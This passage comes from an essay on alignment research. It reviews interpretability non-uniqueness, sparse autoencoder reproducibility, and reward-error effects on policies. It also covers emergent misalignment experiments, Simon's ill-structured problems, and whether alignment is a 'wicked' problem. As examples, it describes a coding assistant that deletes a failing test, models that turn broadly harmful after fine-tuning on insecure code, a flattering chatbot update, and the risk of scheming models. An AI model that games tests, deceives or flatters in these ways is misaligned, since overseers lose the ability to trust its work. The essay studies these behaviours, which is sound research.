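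The network had two hidden layers of three units each. Méloux and colleagues first looked for circuits, meaning parts of the network that still compute the function perfectly with the rest deleted, and found 85. They then listed the ways to read each circuit's units as logic gates consistent with the recorded values. Each circuit had about 536 such readings on average, for a total of more than 45,000 explanations.

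They also searched in the opposite direction, starting from an algorithm and looking for units that could hold its intermediate results. For this search they used a stricter test, overwriting the value in a unit and checking that the output changed as the algorithm predicted. They tried only two algorithms. Both passed perfectly, and there were 159 ways in total to fit them to the network.

The circuit search found more explanations in larger networks. The median rose from 38 to 910,000 when the width of the hidden layers went from two units to five. No network had exactly one explanation, and keeping only the smallest circuits still left more than one.

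These toy networks may have far more capacity than their simple task needs, and the number of valid circuits did fall when Méloux and colleagues trained a network on several functions at once. But the fall levelled off at about four functions, and a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones still had 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers. Méloux and colleagues don't claim to have shown the same for large language models, but they put the burden of proof on anyone who thinks the problem disappears with scale.

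*Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) reports that circuits found from variants of one task can overlap very little, and that a circuit found on one variant may reproduce the model's behaviour poorly on another. This suggests that a model may use several mechanisms for what researchers call a single task. If so, part of the solution is to study one group of examples at a time. Researchers also choose what form the answer takes. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes that researchers in the 1990s described some networks as machines that move between a finite number of states, rather than as circuits.

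Sparse autoencoders address an earlier step, finding the units of meaning that an algorithm might work with. Individual neurons often respond to several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder is a second network trained to rewrite the first network's internal values as a combination of a few "features" from a long list. Ideally, each feature stands for one recognisable thing, such as percentage signs. Some researchers hoped this would produce a complete list of the features a model really uses.

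Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, tested whether separate training runs find the same features. They trained two autoencoders, each with 32,768 features, on the same layer of Pythia 160M, a small language model. They used the same text in the same order and changed only the random starting values. An algorithm then paired features across the two autoencoders to maximize overall similarity. Only 42% of the features had a close counterpart. With nine autoencoders, about 35% of features appeared in just one. In Llama 3 8B, a much larger model, two autoencoders with 131,000 features each shared only 30%. Many of the unmatched features were interpretable, so a single run probably misses real patterns.

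The result depends on the autoencoder's design. An older type agreed more from run to run, and previous studies of it had found that runs shared more than 90% of their features, though the feature lists were shorter. *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024) had also reported that its training runs were robust to the random start. But two autoencoders can perform equally well with different features, and *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) warns in its subtitle that functional behaviour "does not Guarantee Feature Reproducibility".

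*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) gives some reason to worry less about this instability. The features that reappear from run to run carry most of the useful signal, while the unstable ones have little effect individually and mostly respond to rare surface details of the text. Groups of unstable features can also describe the same thing in different ways, much as two maps of a field can have grid lines at different angles. Researchers can then get a reproducible answer about what the group describes, but the data don't determine which set of features is the true one.

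A stronger reply, which Méloux and colleagues consider at length, is that an explanation never needed to be unique. If it predicts what a network will do and lets engineers control the network, they may not care that other explanations work equally well. Physicists accept two formulations of classical mechanics that posit different underlying entities and make identical predictions.

This reply works when someone can check every prediction. "Exclusive or" has four possible inputs, so every explanation that passes on all four predicts the output equally well. A language model has too many possible inputs to test them all, so explanations can agree on every tested input and disagree elsewhere. Control can also fail, because if several circuits can each produce a harmful behaviour, disabling one may leave the behaviour intact. People who look inside a network for signs of scheming care mostly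 about untested situations, where the choice between explanations matters.

### Small errors in the reward

Suppose a developer is choosing between two policies with true scores of 1.00 and 0.99. A scoring error of 0.02 makes the second appear to score 1.01, so the developer picks it. This loses only 0.01 in true score, but the two policies may behave quite differently in ways the score doesn't measure. The first might be a coding assistant that reports a failed test, and the second might be one that quietly deletes the test.

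This example isn't strictly a discontinuity, because an error below 0.01 would have changed nothing. But if the true scores are exactly equal, any error, however small, determines which option scores higher. Xu (2025) proves a general version of this in *The Policy Cliff*. The value of the best policy changes smoothly with the reward. The best policy itself also changes continuously where each state has a single best action and still has one under slightly different rewards, but it can jump where two actions tie. Xu thinks ties are common for language models, since many different answers can earn the same reward. For example, if the reward depends only on the final answer, honest reasoning ties with a lucky shortcut followed by an invented justification.

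There is a standard fix, which rewards the policy for keeping some randomness. With two options, it chooses the first with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−d/T))

where d is the first option's score minus the second's, and T is a positive number that sets how random the choice is. In the example above d goes from 0.01 to −0.01. With T = 0.1, the probability of the first policy falls from 52.5% to 47.5%, so the jump has gone, but the developer now gets the worse policy almost half the time. With T = 0.001 it falls from 99.995% to 0.005%. That is continuous too, and of no practical use.

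Developers also commonly penalise a model for moving away from its earlier behaviour, which Xu describes as another way to break ties. This penalty helps if the earlier behaviour was good. Xu uses the theory to explain known failures, including deceptive reasoning and ignored instructions. However, the theorems describe an optimal policy, which training seldom reaches, and much of Xu's evidence comes from reinterpreting other people's experiments after the fact.

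### Narrow training with broad effects

A more direct test is to change the training data slightly. Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on a smaller set of examples. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which Betley and co-authors fine-tuned models to write insecure code when asked for help with programming. The models then misbehaved on subjects unrelated to code, praising Nazis, lying about facts and giving dangerous medical advice. This effect is known as emergent misalignment. According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), it did not appear when the code was secure, or when the request said that the insecure code was for teaching.

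Others have reproduced emergent misalignment. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) found that training on insecure code lowered alignment scores in all four model families it examined. *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* (2026) lists reproductions with other data, such as bad medical advice, and mentions the objection that nobody trains a real product on such narrow data.

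Emergent misalignment is partly a failure of uniqueness. A model can fit a set of harmful examples by misbehaving on that one subject or by misbehaving generally, and the examples don't determine which. Soligo and colleagues (2026) compared the two solutions in *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* and found that the general one fits the training data better and holds up better when disturbed. Models can still learn the narrow one. A forum write-up of the work describes getting it by adding a penalty for changing behaviour on other subjects, which is again regularisation. The paper also mentions a survey in which experts failed to predict emergent misalignment.

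On the whole, the change seems to be gradual rather than abrupt. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that misalignment usually grows steadily as a model fits the narrow examples more closely. They also varied how the learning rate changed during training to look for a better-behaved model that fitted the examples equally well, but didn't find one, so the bad outcome was fairly repeatable in that experiment.

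Dubiński and colleagues found a more complicated pattern when they trained GPT-4o on mixtures of insecure code and harmless conversations. On the usual test questions, the model gave misaligned answers less than 0.4% of the time, even when 90% of the mixture was insecure code. When they told it to format its answers as Python code, the rate was 22.3% with 20% insecure code and 25.0% with 90%, so most of the effect was already present at 20%. On some individual questions, misalignment appeared suddenly above a certain proportion of insecure code, or peaked and then declined as the proportion rose. They trained extra models to make sure this was not noise.

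*An Emergent Mirage* (2026) is more sceptical of emergent misalignment. It reproduced the effect but found it very sensitive to details of the data. A few good examples at first seemed to cure a misaligned model almost at once, but this depended largely on the length of the responses. After the experimenters evened out the lengths, models could switch repeatedly between misaligned and aligned. This weakens the idea that fine-tuning gives a model a lasting bad character. It also strengthens the case for instability, since response length ought to have nothing to do with whether a model becomes dangerous.

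None of these experiments proves a discontinuity in the mathematical sense, and no finite set of experiments could. There is also reason to doubt that one exists, because almost all the arithmetic in a training run is continuous. A slight enough change in the weight on each example should therefore change the probabilities of a model's answers only slightly. But Hadamard's condition doesn't limit how much a realistic error in the data can change the model's behaviour, which is what matters in practice.

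### The choice of distance

Xu notes that whether the map from rewards to policies is continuous depends on what it means for two policies to be close. If closeness means earning nearly the same score, the two policies at 1.00 and 0.99 are close, and switching between them is a small change. Continuity also depends on how one measures the distance between data sets. If any two different data sets count as a full unit apart, every map is continuous, because there are no small errors.

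The objection is mathematically correct, but it doesn't make the choice of distance arbitrary. A useful distance between data sets has to treat the errors people actually make, such as a few wrong labels, as small, which rules out the trick in the last sentence. A useful distance between models has to treat the differences that someone would mind as large. In another experiment, Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on recipes, a fifth of which were for fish and contained poison. The model never gave a misaligned answer to the prompt "Hey I feel bored on a road trip", but it did so 8.7% of the time when "road trip" was changed to "fishing trip". If distance were measured with the first prompt, it would be zero between this model and a harmless one. A developer who thought to try the second prompt would measure a clear gap, but the misalignment in a real product may depend on a cue that nobody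 has thought of.

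## Simon's case that machines can work on ill-structured problems

Hadamard's conditions apply only to a problem that someone has already specified. In his 1973 paper, Simon considered whether a machine can work on a problem that nobody has fully set up for it.

McCarthy had already proposed, in *The Inversion of Functions Defined by Turing Machines* (1956), that a problem is well-defined if there is a test for proposed solutions. In principle, a machine needs only such a test, because it can try every possible answer in order until one passes. McCarthy compared this to looking for a proof by checking all possible English essays. He added that some worthwhile problems aren't well-defined, such as those with fairly satisfactory answers but no practical way to tell whether a better one exists. In his *Commentary on "The inversion ..."* (1982), he recalled that the approach used no common sense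 or knowledge of the subject and hadn't seemed promising even at the time.

Walter Reitman analysed the thoughts a composer spoke aloud while writing a fugue. Almost the only constraint at the start was that the result be a fugue, and Reitman called even that an open constraint, meaning it was only partly specified. The composer supplied the other constraints while writing. Allen Newell, who worked closely with Simon, defined ill-structured problems as those for which only "weak" methods are available, meaning general methods that need little knowledge of the subject. One example in *The Test Incorporation Hypothesis and the Weak Methods* is hill climbing, which means repeatedly making whatever small change improves the result. In *Automatic Problem Solving*, Sacerdoti judged weak methods insufficient in practice for problems of any real complexity.

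### Six requirements

Simon's requirements rely on the idea of a problem space, which is easiest to see in a puzzle. Reed (2016), in *The Structure of Ill-Structured (and Well-Structured) Problems Revisited*, uses one in which five missionaries and five cannibals have to cross a river in a boat that holds three. If cannibals outnumber missionaries on a bank or in the boat, the cannibals eat the missionaries. A state of the puzzle records who is on which bank and where the boat is, and a move is a crossing. The problem space consists of all the states and the moves between them, and the shortest solution takes 11 crossings.

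For Simon, a problem is well structured to the extent that it meets some or all of these requirements:

1. There is a definite test for any proposed solution, and a mechanical way to apply it.
2. At least one problem space can represent the starting state, the goal, and every state the solver might reach or consider on the way.
3. A problem space can represent the legal moves, and also any other moves the solver might consider.
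4. One or more problem spaces can represent any knowledge the solver can acquire about the problem.
5. If solving the problem involves acting on the outside world, the problem space reflects with complete accuracy how the world will respond.
6. All of this takes only a practicable amount of computation and search.

The river puzzle meets all of these requirements. But Simon denied that the list could be made into a formal definition, because most of the requirements describe a relation between a problem and a solver. What counts as "practicable", for example, depends on how much computing power and patience the solver has.

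### Theorems, chess and a house

Proving a theorem in formal logic looks like an ideal well-structured problem, because a program can check a proposed proof mechanically and there is no outside world to predict. But the solver may need knowledge that was not part of the original problem. Suppose someone removes two diagonally opposite corners from a chessboard and asks whether 31 dominoes can cover the other 62 squares. Trying arrangements could take a very long time. The question becomes easy once the solver considers the squares' colours, which the original problem did not include. Every domino covers one black and one white square, while the two missing corners have the same colour.

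Simon made the same point about logic, where a person may find a proof by reasoning about the formal system from outside it or by analogy with another proof. He noted that programs had already done both. But if the solver of a well-structured problem may use only resources listed in advance, then proving a theorem that needs a new idea is an ill-structured problem, even though a proposed proof can be tested perfectly.

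Simon described chess as well structured in the small and ill structured in the large. "Best move" has an exact meaning in principle, but finding it takes far too much computation, so a program chooses the move that scores highest on some approximate measure. Choosing a move this way is a well-structured problem. Playing a whole game is ill structured because the score only predicts what will happen, the opponent may reply unexpectedly, and the player can't take a move back. The player therefore has to keep redefining the problem as the game goes on.

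An architect who designs a house from scratch starts with almost none of the six requirements. The architect has no definite test for a good house. Nobody could list every structure and material that the architect might consider; Simon's own attempt includes reinforced concrete, camel hides and ice. Drawings and models predict the finished building imperfectly. Frank Lloyd Wright's roofs, for example, often leaked, which he presumably didn't intend. Some relevant information also turns up late in the process, almost by accident.

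Simon concluded that hardly any problems are well-structured to begin with, and that people make well-structured problems by formalising ill-structured ones for a particular solver. For example, Question A, about learning from a weaker model, has a definite test because researchers decided to measure the performance gap recovered.

### How a machine could design a house

In rough outline, Simon's architect starts with a few constraints from the client, such as the number of rooms and a budget. The task reminds the architect of other things to settle early, including the building plot, the style and the number of storeys. The architect then divides the house into parts, and some of these into smaller parts, one of which is the heating system. For that part, memory or a handbook supplies requirements that nobody had mentioned, such as keeping the house at 70°F when it is −5°F outside. Choosing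 a furnace is now a small problem with a definite test. If the house loses 500 units of heat an hour for each degree of difference, the furnace has to supply 75 × 500 = 37,500 units an hour.

A machine could do the same with two components. One is a problem solver like the General Problem Solver, an early program that compared the current state with the goal and looked up an operation to reduce the difference. The other is a recognition system connected to a large memory. It scans the current problem and the outside world for familiar features and retrieves stored information about them. It can interrupt the problem solver to add a constraint, goal or option, and the solver then continues with the altered problem.

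Simon thought the two had to alternate because a problem solver can take in only a little information at a time, and most of a large memory is irrelevant at any given moment. The same scheme works for a robot, except that much of the new information comes from the robot's surroundings. Its internal map leaves things out and some of its predictions fail, so it has to keep revising the problem.

As evidence that complex design happens this way, Simon quoted Sir Oswyn Murray's 1923 account of how the British navy designed a battleship. The Sea Lords specified the speed, range, guns and armour they wanted, and the Director of Naval Construction drew up rough schemes with cost estimates. The engineers then settled the positions of shafts and funnels, and the ordnance department placed the guns and magazines. Specialists in torpedoes, electricity, boats and wireless joined as the design reached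 their subjects. The departments served as the memory, and consulting them was retrieval. About fourteen took part, each with a fairly well-structured task, although the process as a whole met none of the six requirements.

Simon stressed that when a designer works this way, the solution to one part can undo the solution to another. Suppose the architect adds a large window after the furnace has been chosen. The house now loses more heat, so the furnace is too small, but nobody repeats the calculation. The finished design may pass every final test that someone thinks to apply and still violate a requirement it met earlier. Other requirements may never have come to mind. A good designer reduces the risk by making the parts as self-contained as possible and by fixing some overall decisions early. The navy also held conferences to settle conflicts between departments. Whether alignment research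 divides into sufficiently self-contained parts is disputed.

### Structure depends on the solver

One of Simon's two main claims is that how well structured a problem is depends on who is solving it, partly because solvers differ in computing power. Draughts has about 500 billion billion possible positions, and Reed recounts that it took hundreds of computers nearly two decades to produce a program, announced in 2007, that never loses. More computing power had made a previously hopeless search barely practicable, though the rules of the game were the same.

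Knowledge can matter as much as power. Reed describes a study of three experienced programmers who each had to design a program for indexing a book. One could recall most of the design, while another kept having to go back and correct mistakes. Even one piece of information can make a problem easier. People find it hard to make III = III + III true by moving one match, because the answer, III = III = III, has two equals signs. Once they know that this is allowed, they solve such problems as easily as other match puzzles.

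Calling an alignment research question "ill-structured" is therefore incomplete without saying for which problem solver, and the label may be out of date after the next model appears. But more computing power doesn't help equally with every requirement. Faster computers make more search practical, and a larger memory makes more options available, but neither settles what makes a house good. Even if the architect adopts a test for that, the client can still reject it.

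### No new kind of mechanism

Simon's other main claim is that solving ill-structured problems doesn't require unknown kinds of mechanism. He argued that programs had been handling ill-structured aspects of problems for years. An early chess program he wrote with Newell and a colleague had separate components for goals such as king safety, and features of the position determined which components generated moves. Such programs lacked a very large memory that could repeatedly change the problem. Simon expected that adding one would mean extending existing methods rather than inventing new ones.

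In 1973 Simon was extrapolating, since he had no program that could design a house. He admitted that researchers had little experience with large stores of knowledge and that unforeseen difficulties might appear. He also faced the objection that the real work lies in structuring a problem, which people do before the machine starts. He agreed that much of the effort goes there. But he and Newell replied that if all of it did, only the first of a series of similar tasks would be a problem, because the solver could reuse the same structure for the rest.

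Simon (1987), in *The Scientist as Problem Solver*, extended the claim to research, including the work of finding a problem. As an example, he described his own 1935 study of how Milwaukee divided its recreation budget between maintaining playgrounds and paying people to lead activities. Economics had taught him to expect the city to divide the money so that an extra dollar would do equal good on either side. He found nobody reasoning that way, and couldn't see how anyone would measure the good. This surprise led him to ask how people decide when they can't calculate the best option, a question he was still working on 52 years later.

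Simon saw nothing here that a machine couldn't do. He and Deepak Kulkarni had built KEKADA, a program that simulated Hans Krebs's discovery of how the body makes urea. When a result differed from its prediction, KEKADA looked for an explanation. Other programs arrived at the same laws as past scientists when given roughly the same information. This evidence is weaker than it sounds, because programmers who know how a discovery turned out also know which information matters. Simon acknowledged that he hadn't worked out what KEKADA would need to repeat his own discovery.

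Some recent writers use Simon's distinction to support a more pessimistic view of machines. *Some things to know about achieving artificial general intelligence* (2025) argues that AI has succeeded only on well-structured problems, usually after people had simplified ill-structured ones. *What Understanding Means in AI-Laden Astronomy* (2026) describes a possible division of labour in which AI solves problems while problem finding "remains distinctively human". These may fairly describe how people have used AI, but Simon's claim was about what machines could do, and the fact that people structured the problems in past successes doesn't show that machines can't do so.

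### What the claims imply for research agents

Simon suggested that the architect's whole procedure could be a system of productions, which are rules of the form "if this feature is present, do that". *Cognitive Architectures for Language Agents* (2023) describes a language model as a probabilistic version of such a system, because the model takes text and samples a continuation. Nobody can read the model's rules, but they apply to far more situations than hand-written ones. By this analogy, a language model provides the large memory that Simon's programs lacked. Like the robot, a research agent that can also look up papers and run experiments has a source of outside information. If Simon was right, there is no general reason such an agent could not work on an ill-structured alignment question.

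*Pro² Agent* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) describes a machine-learning research agent that resembles his scheme. Most such agents edit a program, test it and keep the better version. This one also maintains a "Problem State", a list of obstacles that may be limiting performance, with possible remedies for each and its confidence in each remedy. It tests one change at a time and adjusts its confidence according to the result. To choose the next test, it divides its confidence in each remedy by one more than the number of times it has tackled that obstacle, and picks the remedy with the highest score. A remedy with confidence 0.8 for an obstacle it has tackled three times scores 0.2, so the agent would first test a remedy with confidence 0.3 for an obstacle it hasn't tried.

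On MLE-Bench, a set of machine-learning competitions, the agent reached medal standard in 70.7% of tasks within 24 hours, matching the best reported result, and in 76.0% within 48 hours. But each competition has a fixed scoring rule. The agent revises its view of what is preventing a high score, whereas Simon's architect also has to work out what to aim for.

In *Cognitive Foundations for Reasoning and Their Manifestation in LLMs*, Li, Kargupta and colleagues (2025) studied how language models approach less structured problems, analysing 192,000 records of reasoning from 18 models and 1,346 from people thinking aloud. The models had nearly every element of human reasoning the researchers listed, but they most often began to build a solution before working out what the problem was. In successful attempts, both models and people identified the important features and constraints first. Telling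 the strongest models to follow the pattern of successful attempts raised their accuracy on ill-structured problems by 9.7 percentage points, but weaker models did worse when told to do the same.

Both results fit Simon's claims. The strongest models needed better organisation rather than a new mechanism, and the same instructions helped one solver and hurt another. But measuring accuracy requires a way to mark answers right or wrong, so even these problems had some kind of test.

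Simon's claims are about whether a machine can work on a problem, not whether people can trust its answer. The client for a badly designed house soon finds out that the roof leaks, but a mistaken answer to question D, about scheming, may come to light only after the model has done harm. Li and colleagues also found that models' reasoning stayed highly coherent when it was wrong, while people's tended to become incoherent, so a reader gets less warning of a model's mistake. Even if an agent can answer a question well, people shouldn't hand the question over if they can't tell a good answer from a bad one.

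### Objections from design research

Several researchers who study designers think Simon made design look too much like puzzle-solving. Goel (1992), in *Comparison of Well-Structured & Ill-Structured Task Environments and Problem Spaces*, compared the two. He asked professional designers to think aloud for two to three hours while they worked on tasks such as designing an automated post office for the Berkeley campus. He reported results for three of the designers, along with older records of two students solving a puzzle in which each letter stands for a digit and DONALD + GERALD = ROBERT.

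Explicit deduction produced 1.3% of the designers' statements and 41% of the students'. The architect divided the post office into 34 parts and made about 7% of the possible connections between them, while one of the students divided the puzzle into its six columns and made 20%. Designers kept and improved partial solutions, but the student learned little from a wrong path in the puzzle except that it was wrong. Designers also tried to change the task to suit what they knew. Goel's explanation is that most constraints on a design are negotiable, but the rules of a puzzle define it, so anyone who breaks them is no longer solving it.

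The sample is tiny, and it compares experienced professionals with undergraduates, so some of the differences may come from expertise. Simon's defenders can also point out that Goel found the two kinds of problem hard to tell apart at the level of individual states and operations, where researchers normally define problem spaces. Goel reasonably insists that the larger patterns are no less real, but the same basic mechanism could produce the patterns seen with both kinds of problem. He describes designers as retrieving information from memory and outside sources to construct the problem space, which is very close to what Simon proposed. Still, Goel's findings give a reason not to infer that an agent good at puzzles will be good at open-ended work, where it has to judge which constraints to question. People would also want to know if an agent had swapped their question for an easier one without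 telling them.

Dorst (2006), in *Design Problems and Design Paradoxes*, goes further and objects to the reasoning itself, pointing out that two things can differ even if nobody can draw a sharp line between them. He is right, and this counts against Simon's suggestion that perhaps only the size of the knowledge base separates the two kinds of problem. It counts less against Simon's claim about machines, because one kind of machine might handle both kinds of problem however much they differ. Testing that would require building such a machine.

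Dorst also finds the argument circular. In his view, Simon assumes that people can solve only well-structured problems and then describes the architect as converting ill-structured problems into well-structured ones, without data showing that architects do this. This is largely fair as a criticism of the 1973 paper, where the closest example to a real case of design is Murray's battleship. Goel's later study gives Simon some support, because it found that designers' work became more constrained and structured as they moved from first ideas to details.

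Dorst's deepest objection is that each step in a design depends on how the designer interpreted the earlier ones, so two designers can end up working on quite different problems. He concludes that there may be no fixed "design problem" at any point, and that the problem and its solution develop together. Simon could accept much of this, since in his scheme the problem keeps changing, and he noted that starting with the façade leads to a different house from starting with the floor plan. But he said little about how a recognition system would arrive at a useful interpretation. Language models can often produce one, though nobody can fully explain how. Alignment research faces a further difficulty, because a solver that helps decide what the problem is also helps decide what counts as success, and an AI solver's judgement may be one of the things the research is supposed to check.

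Reed had worked with Simon on the river puzzle in 1975, and four decades later he reviewed the research on puzzles, classroom problems and design. He concluded that the same principles apply to all three, but differently as problems become less structured. For example, giving people a halfway point as an intermediate goal in the river puzzle cut their average number of moves from 30 to 20. Designers also break their work into intermediate goals, but they return to finished parts and revise them. Analogies help with many puzzles, but people who saw sample toys before inventing their own produced toys like the samples, even when told not to.

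The phrase "apply differently" is so vague that almost any finding would fit it. Reed's evidence also comes mostly from people, so it supports Simon's account of human thinking more directly than his prediction about machines. Reed leaves open whether some problems are harder than any he considered. He mentions Rittel and Webber's example of street crime, which could be a symptom of moral decay, permissiveness or a lack of opportunity, and each diagnosis leads to a different problem.

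## The dispute over calling alignment a wicked problem

Simon's architect has one client, who can accept or reject the house, whereas Rittel and Webber wrote about problems with thousands of clients who disagree. Earlier generations of American planners had paved the streets, piped in clean water and built sewers, and nearly everyone agreed that these were improvements. When planners turned to poverty, school curricula and urban motorways, they met protests in the courts and on the streets. Rittel and Webber thought the planners had misjudged what kind of problem they were facing. The two called a problem "tame" if it is clear what the task is and whether someone has done it, as with solving an equation or finding checkmate in five moves, and "wicked" if neither is clear.

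Rittel and Webber used "wicked" to mean malignant or tricky, not evil. But they thought it "morally objectionable" for planners to treat a wicked problem as though it were tame, to tame one too early, or to deny that social problems are wicked. If they are right, the same objection applies to anyone who substitutes a benchmark for a dispute about what an AI system should do and then reports the score as progress on the dispute.

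### The ten properties

Rittel and Webber list ten properties of wicked problems. Most are the lack of something that people can rely on when they solve tame problems.

A wicked problem has no definitive formulation, because the information someone needs to describe it depends on the solutions they have in mind. If poverty means low income, for example, one has to ask why incomes are low. The cause may be a weak economy, a lack of skills or poor health, and the last two bring schools and health services into the description. Anyone who calls one of these the root cause has also chosen the remedy, so planners can't finish describing the problem before they start solving it. Rittel and Webber say the same about mathematical optimisation. A computer can search for the best plan once someone has decided which plans are possible and how to score them, but they call those decisions the wicked part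 and think they very likely matter more than the search.

Wicked problems also lack a stopping rule. A planner could always do better with more work, and stops when time, money or patience runs out. Solutions are good or bad rather than true or false, and the many people entitled to judge them will do so by their own interests and values. There is also no immediate or final test of a solution, because a policy has effects for decades and the late ones may outweigh the early benefits.

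Trial and error also has consequences that are hard to undo. Planners can't easily correct a motorway after building it to see how it works, and an experimental curriculum affects its pupils into adult life. Rittel and Webber call every solution to a wicked problem a "one-shot operation" and add that attempts to reverse a solution create new wicked problems.

A solver can't list all the possible solutions to a wicked problem, or even the permitted moves, because no rulebook covers what a government might try the way the rules of chess cover every situation on the board. Experience with one case may not carry over to the next, since every wicked problem is essentially unique. A city building an underground railway may look a lot like San Francisco, but differences in how people commute could matter more than all the similarities.

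Two of the properties concern causes. Any wicked problem can be a symptom of another one, and there is no logical rule for choosing the level at which to tackle it. Success at a low level can do harm higher up. For example, an organisation that computerises an administrative process may save money but then find it harder to change how it works. A wicked problem also has several possible explanations, and there is no procedure for identifying the correct one. When a scientific hypothesis predicts an effect that doesn't occur, that counts against it, but supporters of an explanation in a policy dispute can deny that its prediction failed or blame something else.

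Suppose a company thinks its chatbot gives harmful advice because the training data included too few examples of safe advice. It adds more, and over the next year complaints rise by 10% while use rises by 15%. The company can say that the rate of complaints fell, and its critics can say that the chatbot harmed more people. Both sides can keep their explanations, because no one can rerun the year without the new examples.

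The last property is that the planner has no right to be wrong. Scientists' colleagues don't blame them for proposing hypotheses that others later refute, but planners are liable for how their plans affect people.

### The case that alignment is wicked

Gruetzemacher (2018), in *Rethinking AI Strategy and Policy as Entangled Super Wicked Problems*, applied the idea to the development of safe artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with abilities about as broad as a person's. He took the term "super wicked" from work on climate change, where it refers to wicked problems in which time is running out, no central authority is in charge, the people who want to end the problem are also causing it, and decision-makers favour short-term benefits despite strong evidence of later harm.

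Gruetzemacher found all four features of a super wicked problem in the case of AGI. For example, no intergovernmental body was working on its safety, and customers who bought AI products were helping to pay for the next ones. He also thought people were unlikely to put off the benefits of increasingly capable AI for the sake of the long term. He saw less hope in one respect than with climate change, where everyone gains from cooperation. He added that choosing a desirable future for all of humanity is arguably another super wicked problem, because no single future is objectively best.

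Most of this concerns strategy and policy, such as who builds AGI and under what rules. It describes a race between companies and countries well, but only the last point applies easily to alignment research questions. The lack of a world authority, for example, doesn't make it harder to find out which algorithm a network implements.

LaCroix comes closer to the research questions, though he argues for his view without the word "wicked". He compares an AI system to an agent in the economist's sense, someone who acts on behalf of a principal. Such arrangements can go wrong because the agent pursues a faulty proxy, because the principal can't see what the agent is doing, or because there are several principals who want different things. Fixing one fault doesn't fix the others, so a transparent system that performs almost perfectly may still serve its owners at everyone else's expense.

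LaCroix concludes that talk of "solving" alignment is a category mistake. He regards alignment as a class of problems that people can have to a greater or lesser degree and that institutions have to keep managing. He contrasts alignment with the task of AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins. That task had a narrow, easily formalised target, and few people had a direct stake in how success was defined.

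LaCroix also argues that for sufficiently complex goals it is impossible in principle to measure how misaligned a system is. He reasons that if we could reliably measure the gap between the proxy and the real goal, we could use the measurement to design a better proxy, which we can't do. This goes too far, because a measure can be good enough for checking a system and still too expensive for training it. A hospital could ask a panel of doctors to spend a week reviewing 200 of a system's recommendations, but it couldn't convene the panel for each of a million training examples. His argument is much stronger when the doctors disagree about what a good recommendation is, because a bigger budget won't give the hospital an agreed standard.

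A forum post, *Why “Solving Alignment” Is Likely a Category Mistake*, makes a similar case in two parts, the first about whom an AI system should be aligned to. Users sometimes want harmful things, shareholders want profit, majorities can oppress minorities, and developers are a small and unrepresentative group. The post mentions an update to the chatbot model GPT-4o that flattered users, many of whom rated it highly, before OpenAI withdrew it. An objective morality would avoid the choice between these groups, but humanity hasn't found one. If an AI system claimed to have found one, people couldn't check this without already trusting the system.

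The second part is that the goal keeps changing. Parents raising a child and countries managing an economy never reach a final answer, as one does with a sum. They keep adjusting as circumstances change. By this analogy, alignment is a condition that people maintain.

The word "wicked" appears only in a comment below the post, by a reader who also raises a good objection: an automated system that was generally competent at managing, maintaining and negotiating might count as a solution. Such a system would handle change, much as a thermostat keeps a house at 20°C while the weather outside varies. But a thermostat can't help a family whose members disagree about whether 20°C is too warm. Conflict between the parties is therefore a much better reason than constant change to call alignment wicked.

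### A mixed verdict

In *Ten Hard Problems in Artificial Intelligence We Must Get Right*, Leech, Garfinkel and colleagues (2024) ask which of ten problems on the agenda of the AI2050 research programme are wicked. They think overcoming the technical limits of current AI isn't, because researchers agree on how to tell whether a new method does so. The same goes for finding valuable applications. Aligning systems' goals with human goals and governing the technology well are better candidates, because these problems have no stopping rule and nobody can test the solutions. People would also disagree about what counts as progress, since those who favour democracy want technology that helps informed voters control their government, while others want AI surveillance that protects a ruling elite.

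Even so, Leech and colleagues claim that "suitably realistic and precise versions" of the ten problems are not wicked. They say researchers can make progress by separating the parts that depend on facts from those that depend on values. Once people agree on how to score outcomes, a problem that is mostly about facts should have a near-optimal solution.

Rittel and Webber had already rejected this kind of answer. They thought agreeing on a score was the hard part, and that a more precise version of a problem may be one that was tamed too early. Which side is right depends on the case. Narrowing "make the office assistant behave well" to "make it refuse to explain how to build a bomb" leaves a lot out, but few people would object to the narrower goal, and researchers can work on it. Narrowing it to "make it follow the employer's instructions when an employee objects" is just as precise, but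 it settles the dispute in the employer's favour while looking like a technical clarification.

### Conflicting values and irreversible errors

Leech and colleagues treat alignment as a single problem, but alignment research questions can resemble wicked problems for different reasons, as questions D and E show. Rittel and Webber never considered either question, so the comparison with wicked problems is an inference from their list of characteristics.

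Question E, whose values an AI system should act on, has the properties of wicked problems that depend on disagreement. In the dispute over the office assistant, the employee may see a problem of confidentiality, the employer a problem of how staff use a tool it pays for, and the developer a problem of its own reputation. No fact about the assistant would show that one of these formulations is correct. Even the impossibility theorems about combining rankings apply only after someone has decided what the options are and whose rankings count.

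Question D asks how likely it is that the next model is scheming. Everyone may want the same outcome, and whether the model has a hidden objective is a matter of fact. How well the evidence supports an estimate of 2% doesn't depend on anyone's values either. D therefore lacks one property of wicked problems, that solutions are good or bad rather than true or false, but it has several others. Assessors have no stopping rule and may stop because the launch date has arrived. They can't safely run the decisive test. A new model may differ from its predecessors in the one respect that matters, and a wrong assessment may irreversibly harm other people.

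These differences affect which methods would help with each problem. Better interpretability tools would make D easier even if nobody changed their mind about values, but they would do little for E. A vote may be a fair way to settle some versions of E, but it can't establish whether a model is scheming.

D leads to a dispute about values as soon as someone has to act on the estimate. Even if all the assessors agree that there is a 1% chance of scheming, a company that expects large profits may accept that risk, while people who would share the harm but not the profits may refuse it. *Wicked tendencies in policy problems* (2017) examines climate change, genetically modified food and fracking, and argues that any policy problem can show wicked tendencies however much scientific information decision-makers have. If so, better evidence of scheming won't by itself settle whether to release a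 model. Assessors can still make the estimate separately from the decision, and they have good reason to, because anyone who wants to launch the model will be tempted to prefer a low number.

### Criticism of the concept

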